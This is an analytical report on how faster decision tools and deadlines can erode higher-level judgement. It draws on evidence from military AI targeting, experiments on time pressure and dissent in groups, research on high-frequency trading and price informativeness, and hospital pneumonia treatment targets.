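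Talbert proposes several safeguards:

- The person who finds a target should not be the person who authorises the strike.
- The system should hide its confidence score until the analyst has recorded a first judgement.
- Questioning a target should take no more clicks than approving it.
- The person authorising a strike should state in one sentence why this target qualifies now.

Talbert admits that these measures take time and staff, that units under pressure will find ways around them, and that some make no sense when a crew has seconds to stop a missile. They also mostly improve decisions about options the system has already proposed, so he thinks military doctrine must also specify when a system has to show competing explanations, alternative targets or its own uncertainty.

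Having many options may not be enough for higher-level judgement. A ranked list of fifty targets offers fifty options, but they all assume that the next step is to strike something. Adding another target doesn't change this. The list would need other kinds of options, such as pausing the bombing or offering talks, and there is no reason to expect a targeting system to generate those unless someone asked for them when designing it.

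### How officers keep up

Overloaded officers may also create this problem for themselves. Hill and Gerras, who teach at the US Army War College, compare future commanders to Lucy and Ethel in an episode of the sitcom *I Love Lucy*. The two women have to wrap chocolates on a conveyor belt. As the belt speeds up, they start eating some of the chocolates and hiding others in their hats. The supervisor sees no unwrapped chocolates, concludes that all is well and has the belt run faster.

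Hill and Gerras expect officers who can't slow down the flow of decisions to improvise in three ways. They may bundle decisions, so that one signature covers many recommendations. They may approve whatever the AI suggests. Hill and Gerras quote an Israeli intelligence officer who spent 20 seconds on each target proposed by a system called Lavender, and felt like only "a stamp of approval". Or officers may change the system's settings without permission, for example by switching from detailed reports to summaries or letting the machine handle more cases alone.

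Changing the settings probably harms higher-level judgement the most, because it removes information that might have made someone question the campaign. If an officer sees only a count of destroyed launchers, they may never see a report that the enemy has stopped using launchers. The change also affects officers further up, who may not know that someone has narrowed the reports they receive.

The effect of bundling is less clear. Hill and Gerras object that it hands control of the individual decisions to the machine while everyone still claims that a human is in charge. That is a serious worry about errors in individual strikes. But a commander who approves one package called "air defences around the capital" instead of thirty separate strikes might be more likely to ask what the package is for. The commander has more reason to ask if an officer grouped the targets by purpose than if software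 grouped them by location or order of arrival.

The two essays reach opposite conclusions. Talbert wants to deliberately slow down the most consequential decisions. Hill and Gerras doubt that people can keep useful control in a fast, intense war, and think machines that can decide to kill without human intervention are probably inevitable. Their forecast assumes that commanders in such a war can't slow the pace of decisions, but the attacker in a bombing campaign against a weaker enemy often can.

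### Deadlines and dissent

Suppose the commander does have time for a meeting about the campaign, and one officer thinks it is failing. The others may not listen if they have a strong need for closure, which the psychologists Arie Kruglanski and Donna Webster define in *Motivated closing of the mind* (1996) as a desire for definite knowledge on some issue. People who feel this need strongly tend to reach a conclusion quickly and then hold on to it. Some people have more of it than others, but a deadline, noise or tiredness can increase it in anyone.

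In 1991 Kruglanski and Webster reported an experiment with groups of Israeli scouts who were choosing where to hold a two-week working camp. The options were an established kibbutz with lawns and a swimming pool, and a new desert settlement without indoor bathrooms. The scouts were idealistic and strongly preferred the desert. In each group, the researchers secretly recruited a member of average popularity to argue for or against the majority's choice.

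The recruit spoke at one of three times: near the start of the discussion, near the deadline, or at that same late point but after the researchers had postponed the deadline. The researchers measured how the others' opinions of the recruit changed. Timing made no significant difference when the recruit agreed with the majority. Disagreeing near the start didn't significantly change opinions, but disagreeing late made the recruit clearly less popular, most of all when the deadline was close.

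Postponing the deadline for one group separated the effect of time left from the effect of time already spent talking. Two of the dissenters spoke equally late, but groups treated the one with more time left less harshly, so the approaching deadline itself reduced tolerance. Groups still treated that dissenter more harshly than one who spoke near the start with the same amount of time left. This suggests that people also become less patient with objections the longer they have already talked.

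Noise had a similar effect on students at the University of Maryland. Most of them favoured drug testing for athletes, and they rated a person who argued against it lower when a noisy machine made thinking harder. A follow-up experiment showed that they were annoyed with the dissenter for holding up a conclusion, and not just irritated by the noise. When the group could decide by majority vote instead of unanimously, the noise no longer made people turn against the dissenter.

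Majority voting therefore protects dissenters from resentment, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone considers their argument. A group may be friendly to someone because it can outvote them. The scout and student experiments measured how people felt about the dissenter, not whether the group decided well.

Experiments on unshared information come closer to measuring that. In *Effects of Time Pressure and Informational Access on Hidden Profile Solution* (2002), Bowman put 354 students into 118 groups of three and asked each group to choose the better of two invented cholesterol drugs. The full set of facts favoured Drug B, which had 12 advantages and 9 drawbacks, while Drug A had 9 advantages and 12 drawbacks. But Bowman gave all three members the same six advantages of Drug A and the same six drawbacks of Drug B, and divided the remaining facts among them, so each person saw 7 advantages and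 4 drawbacks for Drug A, and the reverse for Drug B. Before the discussion, 87 per cent preferred Drug A. To find the better drug, group members had to tell each other facts that only one of them knew.

Bowman told half of the groups to take their time and gave the other half a stopwatch. Groups that chose correctly entered a lottery for cash prizes, but in the hurried half only the fastest of them did. Some groups had to discuss the drugs from memory, some kept their fact sheets, and some kept sheets that marked which facts nobody else had. The groups chose the right drug this often:

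| Information during discussion | Unhurried groups | Hurried groups |
|---|---|---|
| From memory | 20.0% | 18.8% |
| With fact sheets | 44.8% | 23.3% |
| With sheets marking each member's unique facts | 71.4% | 42.9% |

Overall, about 45 per cent of the unhurried groups and 27 per cent of the hurried ones chose correctly. This difference was statistically significant, but the differences within each row were not, because each row had fewer groups. The hurried groups talked for an average of 218 seconds and the others for 715, and the hurried groups said they had concentrated more on facts that everyone already knew. *Time Pressure Affects Process and Performance in Hidden-Profile Groups*, the version of the experiment published in 2012, likewise reports that time pressure did the most harm when members had their information in front of them.

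The result surprised Bowman, who had predicted the opposite. In a 1999 experiment by Kelly and Karau, hurried groups with a strong preference for the wrong drug had done slightly better, though the difference only approached significance. Bowman suggests that Kelly and Karau's hurried groups didn't feel very hurried, and may have been more careful because they had to imagine reporting to the company's president. Time pressure did make decisions worse in their experiment when members had only a mild preference for the wrong drug.

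Other research finds that time pressure has mixed but mostly harmful effects. *Time Pressure, Performance, and Productivity* (2012), a review of research on groups, concludes that it generally harms performance by limiting people's capacity to think. Kearney (2022), in *Gender diversity and team performance under time pressure*, reports an experiment with 142 teams of four in which time pressure harmed mixed-gender teams more, because their members withdrew and made less use of each other's information. But Bowman cites studies in which product-development teams made equally good products under time pressure, and mock juries reached their decisions in much the same way whatever their time limit.

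The 2012 review also separates performance from productivity, and Bowman's figures show why that matters. At 218 seconds per decision, hurried groups could make about 16 decisions in an hour of discussion, 4 right and 12 wrong. Unhurried groups could make 5, about 2 right and 3 wrong. If wrong decisions were easy to reverse, as when a staff chooses which photograph to examine next, hurrying might be the better policy. But a government decides only once whether to start a war, so making more decisions an hour has no value.

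These experiments imposed time pressure directly instead of giving one group faster software, so they show what happens in rushed meetings but did not test whether AI causes them. If software shortens the staff work and the commander keeps the original deadline, the meeting could be longer and the dissenter safer. The mechanism works only if the deadline also moves up.

Experiments suggest ways to protect dissent when time is short. When facts known to only one member were marked as such, the success rate of hurried groups rose from 23 to 43 per cent, about the same as that of unhurried groups without the marks. Software that tracks which officer has read which report could add such marks automatically. Webster found that expecting to explain a decision afterwards also helped. Alcohol made groups less likely to mention facts that only one member had, but the effect disappeared when members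 expected to justify their choice on tape. *Is a Meeting Worth the Time?* recommends collecting information from each member privately during a meeting, so that nobody has to interrupt the group to disagree. It adds that executives don't always want to draw this information out.

### How rivals raise the pace

Most of these remedies take time, and a rival may exploit the delay. Crowding out could therefore spread even among organisations that understand it. The Department of War memo describes military AI as a race in which "speed wins", and states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". It calls for new commercial models to be in use within 30 days of their release, and for updates to reach the field faster than an enemy can adapt. Enemy planners who read the memo may reasonably conclude that they need to hurry too.

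The earlier planning example shows how this could reduce deliberation on both sides. Suppose two rival headquarters each spend 48 minutes on staff work and 2 hours on deliberation, and each wants to finish 10 per cent sooner than the other. Neither can shorten the staff work further, so they can only save time on deliberation. The first cuts its total from 2.8 hours to 2.5, the second responds by cutting to 2.3, and so on. After five cuts, the faster side deliberates for 51 minutes and is 10 per cent ahead, the same lead it had after the first cut, when it deliberated for 1 hour and 43 minutes.

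Each cut in thinking time makes sense to the side that makes it, because being slower than the rival seems worse than thinking a little less. Both sides would be better off if they had stopped at the beginning, but neither can easily check how long the other's commander spends thinking. An agreement to deliberate for longer would be much harder to verify than a limit on missiles, which satellites can count. American offices also have reasons to outpace each other as well as China, because the memo has the department's AI office rank projects by speed and impact. Management researchers have described a related "speed trap", in which a company's own fast decisions create a demand for faster ones.

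The spiral has limits, because a side that cuts deliberation too far will start to make mistakes that its rival can exploit and may encourage. Talbert cites reports of Chinese exercises in which one side struck decoy artillery and lost about half its force while the real threats moved freely. A force that strikes whatever its software ranks first is easy to trick this way, and a few such defeats would give it a strong reason to slow down.

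A rival's speed also affects some decisions more than others. If an enemy starts locating guns in minutes, a battery commander has to move the guns sooner after firing. The government's deadline for answering a ceasefire proposal stays the same, but the government may assume it has to hurry because everyone below it is hurrying.

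## Did high-speed trading make markets worse at long-run judgement?

Some kinds of fast trading probably reduce the research that goes into share prices, while others may increase it. Finance is a good place to look for crowding out because markets leave records of both levels of decision. At the lower level, a trader or a program chooses when to place an order and at what price. At the higher level, investors judge what a company is worth. Researchers can check that judgement by measuring price informativeness, which is how well today's share price predicts the company's later earnings.

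### What fast traders do

In algorithmic trading, a computer program decides when and how to place orders. High-frequency trading is its fastest form, in which programs react within thousandths of a second and rarely hold shares overnight. *Market Efficiency in Real Time* (Chordia and Miao, 2019) mentions a company that spent $300 million on a cable between Chicago and New York to save 0.003 seconds on each round trip. *High-Frequency Trading and Price Informativeness* (Gider, Schmickler and Westheide, 2021) cites an estimate that high-frequency traders accounted for about half of trading volume in the United States and a third in Europe in 2014.

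Many of these traders supply liquidity, meaning they stand ready to trade with anyone. One might offer to buy a share at $49.99 and sell it at $50.01. The 2-cent gap, called the spread, is what others pay to trade immediately. Other fast traders demand liquidity by accepting existing offers. If good news makes the share worth $50.10, they try to buy at $50.01 before the seller can withdraw the old offer.

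Prices can become more accurate because traders react to public information or because someone discovers something new. A program can read an earnings announcement and trade on it almost instantly. An analyst might spend a month visiting shops and discover that a retailer's new branches are losing money, long before the company reports it. Speed clearly helps prices reflect the announcement sooner, but the worry is that it makes the analyst's research less profitable.

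Suppose a fund's research shows that a $50 share is worth $52, and the fund wants a million shares. Buying that many pushes the price up, so the fund pays $50.50 on average and gains $1.5 million. If the research cost $1 million, it was worth doing. Now suppose fast traders notice the fund's buying and buy ahead of it, so the fund pays $51.20 on average. It gains only $800,000 and would have done better to skip the research.

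The economist Joseph Stiglitz warned of this effect in 2014. Gider and colleagues describe a later model by Yang and Zhu in which a "back-runner" infers what an investor knows from the investor's past orders. The investor responds by adding random trades as a disguise and doing less research.

This form of crowding out works through incentives, not by giving anyone too many requests to review, as happened to the commander. Different firms also usually make the fast and slow decisions. A headquarters has no back-runner taking the rewards of its commander's thinking, so even a large effect in markets would be only indirect evidence of the effect of fast software inside one organisation.

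### How much do prices reveal before earnings news?

Companies announce their earnings every quarter, usually on dates known in advance. Weller (2018), in *Does Algorithmic Trading Reduce Information Acquisition?*, used these announcements to measure how much investors had already worked out about the earnings. His price jump ratio divides a share's price change around the announcement by its total change from a month before through the announcement, excluding changes explained by the wider market.

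Suppose strong earnings lift a share by 10 percentage points. If 6 points come in the month before the announcement and 4 come with it, the jump ratio is 0.4. If 3 come before and 7 come with it, the ratio is 0.7. The price rises by the same amount in both cases, but in the second, investors worked out less of the news before it was announced.

Weller had data on 54,879 stock-quarters, each covering one company's shares for one quarter. Prices contained 9 to 13 per cent less information before the announcement for each standard deviation of extra algorithmic trading. A standard deviation is a typical distance from the average, so this compares an average share with one that algorithms trade noticeably more. In the example, the early rise would be a little over 5 points instead of 6.

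Algorithmic traders might favour shares that few people research. To account for this, Weller compared shares with different prices. The smallest price step, or tick, was one cent for almost all American shares, which is 0.1 per cent of a $10 share but only 0.01 per cent of a $100 share. The smaller relative tick attracts more algorithmic trading to expensive shares. If a high share price has no other connection with research, the comparison isolates the effect of algorithmic trading. But nobody can test that assumption directly, and expensive shares may differ in other ways.

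### A randomised slowdown

An experiment by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) avoids much of this problem. In October 2016 it began the Tick Size Pilot, which covered about 2,600 companies worth up to $3 billion each. For two years, about 1,200 randomly chosen companies had a five-cent tick, while the others kept a one-cent tick. The SEC wanted to know whether a larger tick would encourage trading in small companies, but the change also slowed the algorithms. Traders now had to improve on someone else's offer by five cents instead of one to get ahead of it, and prices changed less often, so quick reactions were worth less.

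Lee and Watts (2018), in *Tick Size Tolls*, compared how the two groups changed after the pilot began:

| Measure | Effect of the five-cent tick |
|---|---|
| Algorithmic trading (average of four measures) | down 11% |
| Views of company filings on the SEC's website before earnings news | up 1–4% |
| Tendency of share prices to move with the market index | down 4% |
| Price jump ratio | down 4–5% |
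| Trading volume | down 18% |
| Spread, as a share of the price | up 0.24 percentage points |

Price movements before an announcement also became better predictors of whether the earnings would surprise analysts. Prices followed the index less closely, which suggests that they reflected more news about the particular company. These changes all suggest more research, but they are small, and the change in the jump ratio was only marginally significant. The abstract of the version published in 2021 does not list the jump ratio among its findings. The change in filing views matters more than its size suggests, because views record people reading about a company, whereas the other measures infer research from prices.

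This is better evidence than a comparison between shares that algorithms trade heavily and other shares, because companies were assigned to the two groups at random. The groups should therefore have had similar managers, investors and prospects. If research then increased in only one group, the cause must have been the larger tick or chance.

But the SEC randomised tick size, which affected more than speed. Lee and Watts cite two other studies of the pilot in which trading became cheaper for large institutions and more expensive for small investors. Institutions do much of the research, and they may have done more of it because their trades cost less, regardless of what the algorithms did. Slower algorithms may have contributed to the lower costs by making large orders harder to detect, but the pilot can't separate the effect of slower algorithms from the other effects of tick size. A cleaner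 experiment would slow the algorithms without changing the tick size.

### Looking several years ahead

It matters more to society that share prices show which companies deserve investment over the next several years than that they reflect next week's earnings a few days early. Gider and colleagues studied how high-frequency trading affected this on 18 stock exchanges. High-frequency traders arrived on 13 of them between 2003 and 2009, starting in the United States and Germany. The other five, all in Asia, served as a comparison because taxes, fees or trading rules kept such traders out. In Shanghai and Shenzhen, for example, investors may not buy and sell the same share on the same day.

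After the fast traders arrived, share prices predicted companies' cash flows less accurately, especially cash flows further in the future. Accuracy fell by at least half a standard deviation for predictions two or more years ahead, and by about 0.7 standard deviations for five years ahead. Mutual funds also moved their holdings closer to the market index, as one would expect if they were doing less research of their own.

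This study is the most relevant to long-run judgement, but it isn't an experiment, so exchanges that attracted fast traders early may have been changing in other ways. The researchers checked several alternative explanations, including the growth of index-tracking funds, and still found the decline. They also had to estimate when fast trading began from sudden increases in cancelled orders or decreases in trade size, and they acknowledge that these dates are imprecise.

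Less informative prices could also affect what companies do, because managers learn from their own share price. If investors with outside knowledge sell after a company announces a new factory, the managers may reconsider. In a Duke University doctoral dissertation, Yan (2019) found that companies' investment responded less to share prices when algorithmic trading was heavy, and that their performance later declined. Yan thinks algorithms had crowded out investors' research and left managers with less to learn from. If so, fast trading also harms people who have nothing to do with it.

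### Evidence that fast trading helps

Fast trading also has clear benefits. In 2003 the New York Stock Exchange began updating its quoted prices automatically instead of having staff do it by hand. It made the change a few stocks at a time, and this made algorithmic trading easier. Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld (2011), in *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?*, found that spreads then narrowed, particularly for large companies. Narrower spreads make trading cheaper, which should encourage research, because an investor who discovers something keeps more of the profit.

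Prices also absorb public news sooner. Chordia and Miao compared the returns on shares after very good and very bad earnings surprises between 2008 and 2017. Where fast trading was lightest, the difference was 6.3 per cent over the first two days, and a further 4.7 per cent built up over the next 60 trading days as investors slowly caught up. Where fast trading was heaviest, the difference was 12.4 per cent over the first two days and did not change significantly afterwards.

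A large price movement on the day of the announcement is a good sign by this measure, because it can mean that the market reacted fully to the news. It is a bad sign by Weller's, because it can also mean that investors hadn't discovered the news beforehand. Both can be true of the same share. In the Tick Size Pilot, slower trading reduced the immediate reaction by about 7 per cent, but prices didn't drift more afterwards. Lee and Watts conclude that prices had already absorbed some of the news before the announcement.

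In *Trading on Long-Term Information*, a Bank of Canada working paper, Garriott and Riordan (2020) studied the investors whom high-speed trading is supposed to harm. They used records of trading in 307 companies in Toronto from 2005 to 2015, with anonymous codes for the traders, to find investors who repeatedly built up large positions in the right direction before surprising earnings reports. These investors' profits accumulated steadily to about 3 billion Canadian dollars, and their trading volume didn't decline after the financial crisis. The jump ratio didn't worsen either, and shares with more short-term trading had no higher ratios than others, even under Weller's method of comparing shares by price.

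The investors protected themselves by trading patiently. They spread their purchases over weeks, mostly waited for others to accept their offers, and traded most when uninformed investors were also active. Fast traders often ended up selling to them before good news and buying from them before bad news. In the earlier example, a fund that traded this way might still pay only $50.50 per share.

Garriott and Riordan therefore suggest that high jump ratios could instead arise because skilled investors hide their knowledge so well that prices don't move until the announcement. That would weaken any conclusion about research drawn from prices alone, though it doesn't explain why people viewed more company filings during the pilot. The Toronto study was designed to find investors who kept succeeding, so it couldn't show how much research they did or how many people never started doing research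 because it was no longer profitable. It also covered companies in Canada's main index, where large orders are easier to hide than in the small companies of the American pilot.

### Supplying and demanding liquidity

These results would conflict less if the two kinds of fast trading had opposite effects. Ibikunle, Moews and colleagues (2026) tried to separate them in *Data-Driven Measures of High-Frequency Trading*. Nasdaq had once released data that identified high-frequency traders' activity in 120 shares. The researchers used this data to train a machine-learning model to recognise each kind of trading from 24 public measures, such as the number of trades and the quantity of shares on offer. They then applied the model to 8,314 American shares from 2010 to 2023.

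A one-standard-deviation increase in fast trading that demanded liquidity went with 18 per cent less discovery of information before earnings news and 38 per cent wider spreads. The same increase in fast trading that supplied liquidity went with 9 per cent more discovery and 28 per cent narrower spreads. The researchers also found that Weller's measures of algorithmic trading mostly pick up the kind that demands liquidity, which may be why he found only harm.

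The two main estimates behind this explanation are less independent than they look. Ibikunle and colleagues, like Weller, relied on differences in share price. In their data, fast traders demand more liquidity in expensive shares and supply less of it, and those shares jump more at announcements. Attributing the larger jumps to the extra demand gives the 18 per cent, and attributing them to the missing supply gives the 9 per cent. Because demand is higher and supply is lower in the same shares, the two estimates must have opposite signs. The share-price comparison therefore can't show whether demanding liquidity is harmful, supplying it is helpful, or both. A supplementary test, which used a different method and estimated the two effects together, also found opposite signs, with the harmful effect larger.

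The history of the jump ratio loosely fits the explanation. The average ratio rose from about 0.42 in the early 2010s to about 0.60 in 2019, while fast trading that demanded liquidity grew and fast trading that supplied it stayed level. In 2020, fast trading that supplied liquidity increased and the ratio fell sharply. But index funds and disclosure rules also changed during these years, and the pandemic began, so the researchers don't attribute the whole trend to fast traders.

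The study contradicts part of the reassuring account from Toronto. Informed trading by patient investors was 21 per cent lower where fast traders' demand for liquidity was one standard deviation higher, while for impatient investors the difference was only 2 per cent. Patient investors leave offers standing for others to accept, which gives fast traders more chances to trade against offers that have gone out of date. Trading patiently may therefore cost investors money even if it hides what they know.

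Algorithms that improve a market may not benefit the people doing the slow work. In *Algorithmic Trading, Price Efficiency and Welfare* (2023), Corgnet, DeSantis and Siemroth ran laboratory markets in which programs replaced some human traders. Programs that supplied liquidity increased the total gains from trade, but the increase went to the programs, and the remaining humans were no better off.

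### When short-term information gets cheaper

The studies so far mostly concern how one firm's speed reduces another firm's incentive to think. In *Does Alternative Data Improve Financial Forecasting?*, Dessaint, Foucault and Frésard (2021) studied how one task can crowd out another within a single person's work. They looked at cheaper data, not faster trading. Analysts can now buy "alternative data" such as card payments, satellite photographs of car parks and social media posts. These help them estimate a company's sales this quarter, but are little help in predicting whether its research laboratory will produce anything in five years.

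In their model, an analyst forecasts a company's earnings both soon and several years ahead. The analyst puts effort *x* into short-term research and effort *y* into long-term research. Leaving out a fixed cost, the total cost of the effort is:

*a* × *x*² + *b* × *y*² + *c* × *x* × *y*

Here *a* and *b* measure how hard each kind of research is, and *c* measures the strain of doing both. When *c* is above zero, doing more of one kind makes the other more tiring.

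Suppose, with invented numbers, that *a*, *b* and *c* are all 1 and that each unit of effort of either kind is worth 3 to the analyst. The analyst then does best with one unit of each. If new data make short-term research easier, so that *a* falls to 0.75, the best choice becomes 1.5 units of short-term research and 0.75 of long-term research. The analyst does less long-term research only because the extra short-term work has made it more tiring. Long-term research is still as valuable as before, and no harder in itself. If *c* were zero, the analyst would do 1.5 units of long-term research both with and without the new data.

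Long-term forecasts don't always get worse as a result, because knowing a company's current business also helps to predict its future. Let *β* be the proportion of short-term earnings that carries over into later years. If each unit of research removes one unit of variance, the extra half unit of short-term research reduces the long-term forecast's variance by 0.5*β*², while the lost quarter unit of long-term research increases it by 0.25. The forecast gets worse overall if *β* is below about 0.71. This suggests that long-term forecasts might get worse for a young drug company but not for a stable water company.

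The analyst in this model is better off than before and isn't making a mistake. Crowding out can be a sensible response to what a person's job rewards. Giving the long-term forecast to a second analyst would remove the strain of doing both, but both analysts would then have to learn the company's business, and that extra work could outweigh the benefit.

To test the model, Dessaint and colleagues measured how much of the variation in companies' actual earnings each analyst's forecasts explained. They used forecasts by 14,379 American analysts from 1983 to 2017. On average, the forecasts explained about 80 per cent of the variation for earnings due within a year and 31 per cent for those more than four years away. Between the early 1990s and 2017, while alternative data became more common, the short-term figure rose by 11.5 percentage points and the long-term figure fell by 20.

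Much else changed over those 25 years, so the researchers also studied StockTwits, a social network for investors whose messages appear in their data from 2009. Its use spread unevenly, so some analysts were exposed to much more discussion of their companies than others were. An extra standard deviation of exposure improved forecasts for the coming year by 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points and worsened forecasts more than two years ahead by 1.5 to 1.9 points. As the model predicts, the shift was larger for analysts who covered more companies and for those whose companies had less stable earnings. The version published in *The Journal of Finance* in 2024 reaches the same overall conclusion.

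These effects are small, and nobody assigned StockTwits users to companies at random. Companies that attracted a lot of online discussion may also have become harder to predict in the long run for other reasons. Measuring forecasts against how much earnings varied should account for some of this.

*Do financial analysts providing long-horizon forecasts accurately forecast near-term earnings?* gives separate evidence that the two tasks compete. The further ahead analysts forecast, the less accurate they were about the near term. But this trade-off was weaker for analysts who covered more companies, whereas Dessaint and colleagues found that StockTwits had a larger effect on such analysts. Perhaps the best analysts are given more companies to cover and are also better at doing both tasks. Chen and Yu (2026) also found, in *Analysts' Cultural Long-Term Orientation and Their Information Production*,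 that analysts from cultures that emphasise the long term made more long-term forecasts.

The forecasts in the StockTwits test were all made before analysts had modern language models, which could shift effort towards either short-term or long-term research. A model that summarises today's news and sales figures would lower *a*, as the data in the study did. One that reads ten years of patents and technical papers could lower *b*. In the example, reducing *b* to 0.75 and leaving *a* at 1 reverses the result: the analyst does 1.5 units of long-term research and 0.75 of short-term research. A bank that wanted better long-term forecasts could therefore choose its AI tools for that purpose.

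### The crash of 6 May 2010

In the "flash crash" of 2010, trading programs reacted to one another in a way that none of their designers intended. American share prices fell by several per cent within minutes and mostly recovered within the hour. People often cite the crash as proof that markets have become too fast, but it wasn't a failure of long-run judgement, since investors hadn't suddenly stopped researching companies.

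The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates futures markets, described the sequence in a joint report that September. A mutual fund company was selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program set the pace of selling by the trading volume in the previous minute, regardless of price. High-frequency traders bought some of the contracts and quickly passed them back and forth among themselves. This increased trading volume, so the fund's program sold faster, even though few people actually wanted to buy.

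At 2:45:28 p.m., an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. During the pause, the pressure to sell eased and more buyers appeared. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise. The pause didn't protect individual shares on other exchanges. Some of these shares briefly traded at one cent or $100,000 because the only remaining offers were ones nobody had expected to use.

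The five-second pause probably worked by breaking the cycle between the programs and giving new orders time to arrive. Nobody can reconsider the value of 500 companies in five seconds, so the pause doesn't show that more deliberation would have helped. A pause that short also wouldn't help with the loss of research, which takes place over weeks. The crash doesn't show how fast traders behave in a longer crisis, either. Ibikunle and colleagues estimate that in March 2020, when spreads roughly tripled, fast traders supplied a larger share of trading than before, though not nearly enough to keep spreads down.

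Some exchanges have tried a permanent delay, called a speed bump. In July 2017 the NYSE Amex exchange added 700 microseconds (0.0007 seconds) to the round trip of every message, which is too short for a person to notice but long enough to affect a trading program. Ibikunle and colleagues estimate that, in the shares listed there, fast trading that demanded liquidity then fell by 2.8 per cent and fast trading that supplied it fell by 4.6 per cent. Other researchers found that spreads widened. Delaying everyone equally also slows the traders who need speed to keep their offers up to date. An exchange that wants to protect slower investors might do better to delay only orders that accept an existing offer, so that whoever made the offer has time to change it.

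## What happened in hospitals when treatment decisions were sped up?

When American regulators pressed hospitals to treat pneumonia within four hours, doctors at two hospitals seem to have diagnosed it less accurately. At one of them, patients got antibiotics hardly any sooner. Faster tests and AI tools, which give doctors information sooner rather than just setting a deadline, have done better on the whole.

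In hospitals, the diagnosis is the higher-level judgement and starting a drug is the lower-level decision. Unlike in financial markets, the same person often makes both, and an emergency doctor may do so within an hour or two. The choice of drug depends on the diagnosis, so a deadline for treatment is in practice a deadline for the diagnosis too.

### The four-hour rule

Community-acquired pneumonia is a lung infection caught outside hospital. It causes coughing, fever and breathlessness. Heart failure can look much the same at first, but antibiotics don't treat it. In 2003 the Infectious Diseases Society of America recommended starting antibiotics within four hours of hospitalisation. The following year, the federal agency that runs Medicare and the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, adopted four hours as a quality measure, replacing an earlier target of eight, and the public could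 see how each hospital performed.

O'Reilly (2008), in *CMS metric may prompt excessive antibiotic use*, describes the reasons for the change. Some patients had been waiting six, eight or ten hours for their first dose, and a study of hospital records had found that elderly patients who got antibiotics within four hours were less likely to die. But nobody had tested earlier treatment in a randomised trial.

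Welker, Huston and McCue (2008), in *Antibiotic timing and errors in diagnosing pneumonia*, studied 548 adults whom doctors at a Baltimore hospital had diagnosed with pneumonia. Of these, 255 came in during six months under the eight-hour target and 293 during the same months a year later, under the four-hour one. The researchers checked each diagnosis against criteria developed for antibiotic trials. At admission, 45.9 per cent of patients met the criteria under the eight-hour target and 33.8 per cent under the four-hour one (odds ratio 0.61).

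Failing the criteria doesn't prove that a diagnosis was wrong, since more than half of the patients failed them even under the eight-hour target. But the doctors who discharged the patients also agreed with the emergency department's diagnosis less often, in 66.9 per cent of cases, down from 74.5 per cent. The difference was of borderline statistical significance.

The average wait for antibiotics fell only from 167 minutes to 158. Both averages are well under the four-hour target, so most patients probably got antibiotics in time even before the change, and the target could help only those who waited longest. In Baltimore, pressure to act quickly seems to have made diagnosis worse without making treatment much faster, possibly because doctors could spend less time thinking but couldn't shorten the wait for a bed or an X-ray.

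In *Misdiagnosis of community-acquired pneumonia and inappropriate utilization of antibiotics*, Kanwar, Brar and colleagues (2007) compared treatment at a Detroit hospital in the first half of 2003 with the first half of 2005. The proportion of patients who got antibiotics within four hours rose from 53.8 to 65.8 per cent, but the proportion whose final diagnosis was still pneumonia fell from 75.9 to 58.9 per cent. Doctors admitted more patients with normal chest X-rays and used more antibiotics per patient. Death rates did not change significantly.

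The number of patients admitted with a pneumonia diagnosis also grew, from 199 to 319, according to The Hospitalist's *Four-Hour Antibiotic Rule for CAP May Hamper Care*. Together these figures imply that the number who actually had pneumonia rose from about 151 in 2003 to 188 in 2005, while the number who did not rose from about 48 to 131. Pneumonia may have been more common in 2005, or doctors may have lowered their threshold for suspecting it.

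Doctors can lower their threshold for treatment and still estimate each patient's chance of pneumonia as carefully as before. Suppose, with invented numbers, that prompt antibiotics give a patient with pneumonia 4 units of benefit, and that unnecessary antibiotics do any other patient 1 unit of harm. The doctor should treat anyone whose chance of pneumonia is above 20 per cent. If the hospital also suffers a penalty of 4 units whenever a pneumonia patient misses the deadline, the threshold falls to about 11 per cent. Most of the extra patients who get antibiotics won't have pneumonia.

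Some evidence suggests that diagnosis itself suffered. O'Reilly reports that delays in reaching the correct diagnosis increased by 23 per cent in Baltimore. A change of threshold alone wouldn't explain that increase unless the pneumonia label also stopped doctors from looking further. The unnecessary drugs could also do harm. Another study linked the target to overuse of antibiotics and a severe outbreak of *Clostridium difficile*, a bowel infection, at a small rural hospital.

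Dale Bratzler, who helped conduct the research supporting early antibiotics, objected that the Baltimore study covered a single hospital and didn't show a systematic problem. The Detroit results partly address this objection, but two hospitals are still very few, and a comparison between years can't rule out other changes. Bratzler also pointed out that in 2005, after the Baltimore study ended, the regulators made clear that patients with an uncertain diagnosis didn't count towards the target. This exemption is sensible because it lets a doctor write "not sure yet" without hurting the hospital's score, but neither study compared diagnoses with and without it.

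The rule's benefit was also doubtful. *Evidence behind the 4-hour rule for initiation of antibiotic therapy* (2008) reviewed 13 observational studies and found no reliable reduction in deaths among stable patients. One weak study found a large benefit. The only study that both followed patients forward in time and adjusted for a standard severity score found more deaths among those who got antibiotics within four hours.

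In March 2008 the Medicare agency said it would stop reporting four-hour results and use a six-hour target instead. Kanwar had suggested that six hours might leave enough time to evaluate patients better. Mark Metersky, who was on an expert panel for the agency, still thought patients with pneumonia did better with antibiotics within four hours, but said the agency had compromised because of possible unintended consequences. McCue, one of the Baltimore researchers, called the new target "a weak attempt at saving face".

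None of this involved AI. The pressure came from a published target, so the case is better evidence about judging people by their speed than about giving them fast tools. It is more like the Department of War's monthly reports on cycle time than the Maven software. It still suggests that a deadline for acting can damage the judgement behind the action, even when people act hardly any faster.

### Settling on a diagnosis too soon

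A deadline might do this damage by causing premature closure, settling on a diagnosis or explanation before considering the alternatives. Doctors often blame premature closure for errors, but researchers have usually inferred it afterwards from the errors themselves. In *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*, Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) tried to observe it directly by timing people as they read.

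In one study, 58 medical students in the United Arab Emirates read 12 written cases. Some cases began or ended with a distracting finding that pointed to the wrong disease. For example, the notes on a man with cirrhosis of the liver mentioned an operation for prostate cancer five years earlier, so a student might conclude that the cancer had returned.

The students scored an average of 27 per cent without a distracting finding, 17 per cent with one at the end and 11 per cent with one at the beginning. They also read faster when it came at the beginning, spending 0.44 seconds on each word instead of 0.49. They may have decided what was wrong and then paid less attention to the rest. A distracting finding at the end didn't significantly change their reading time.

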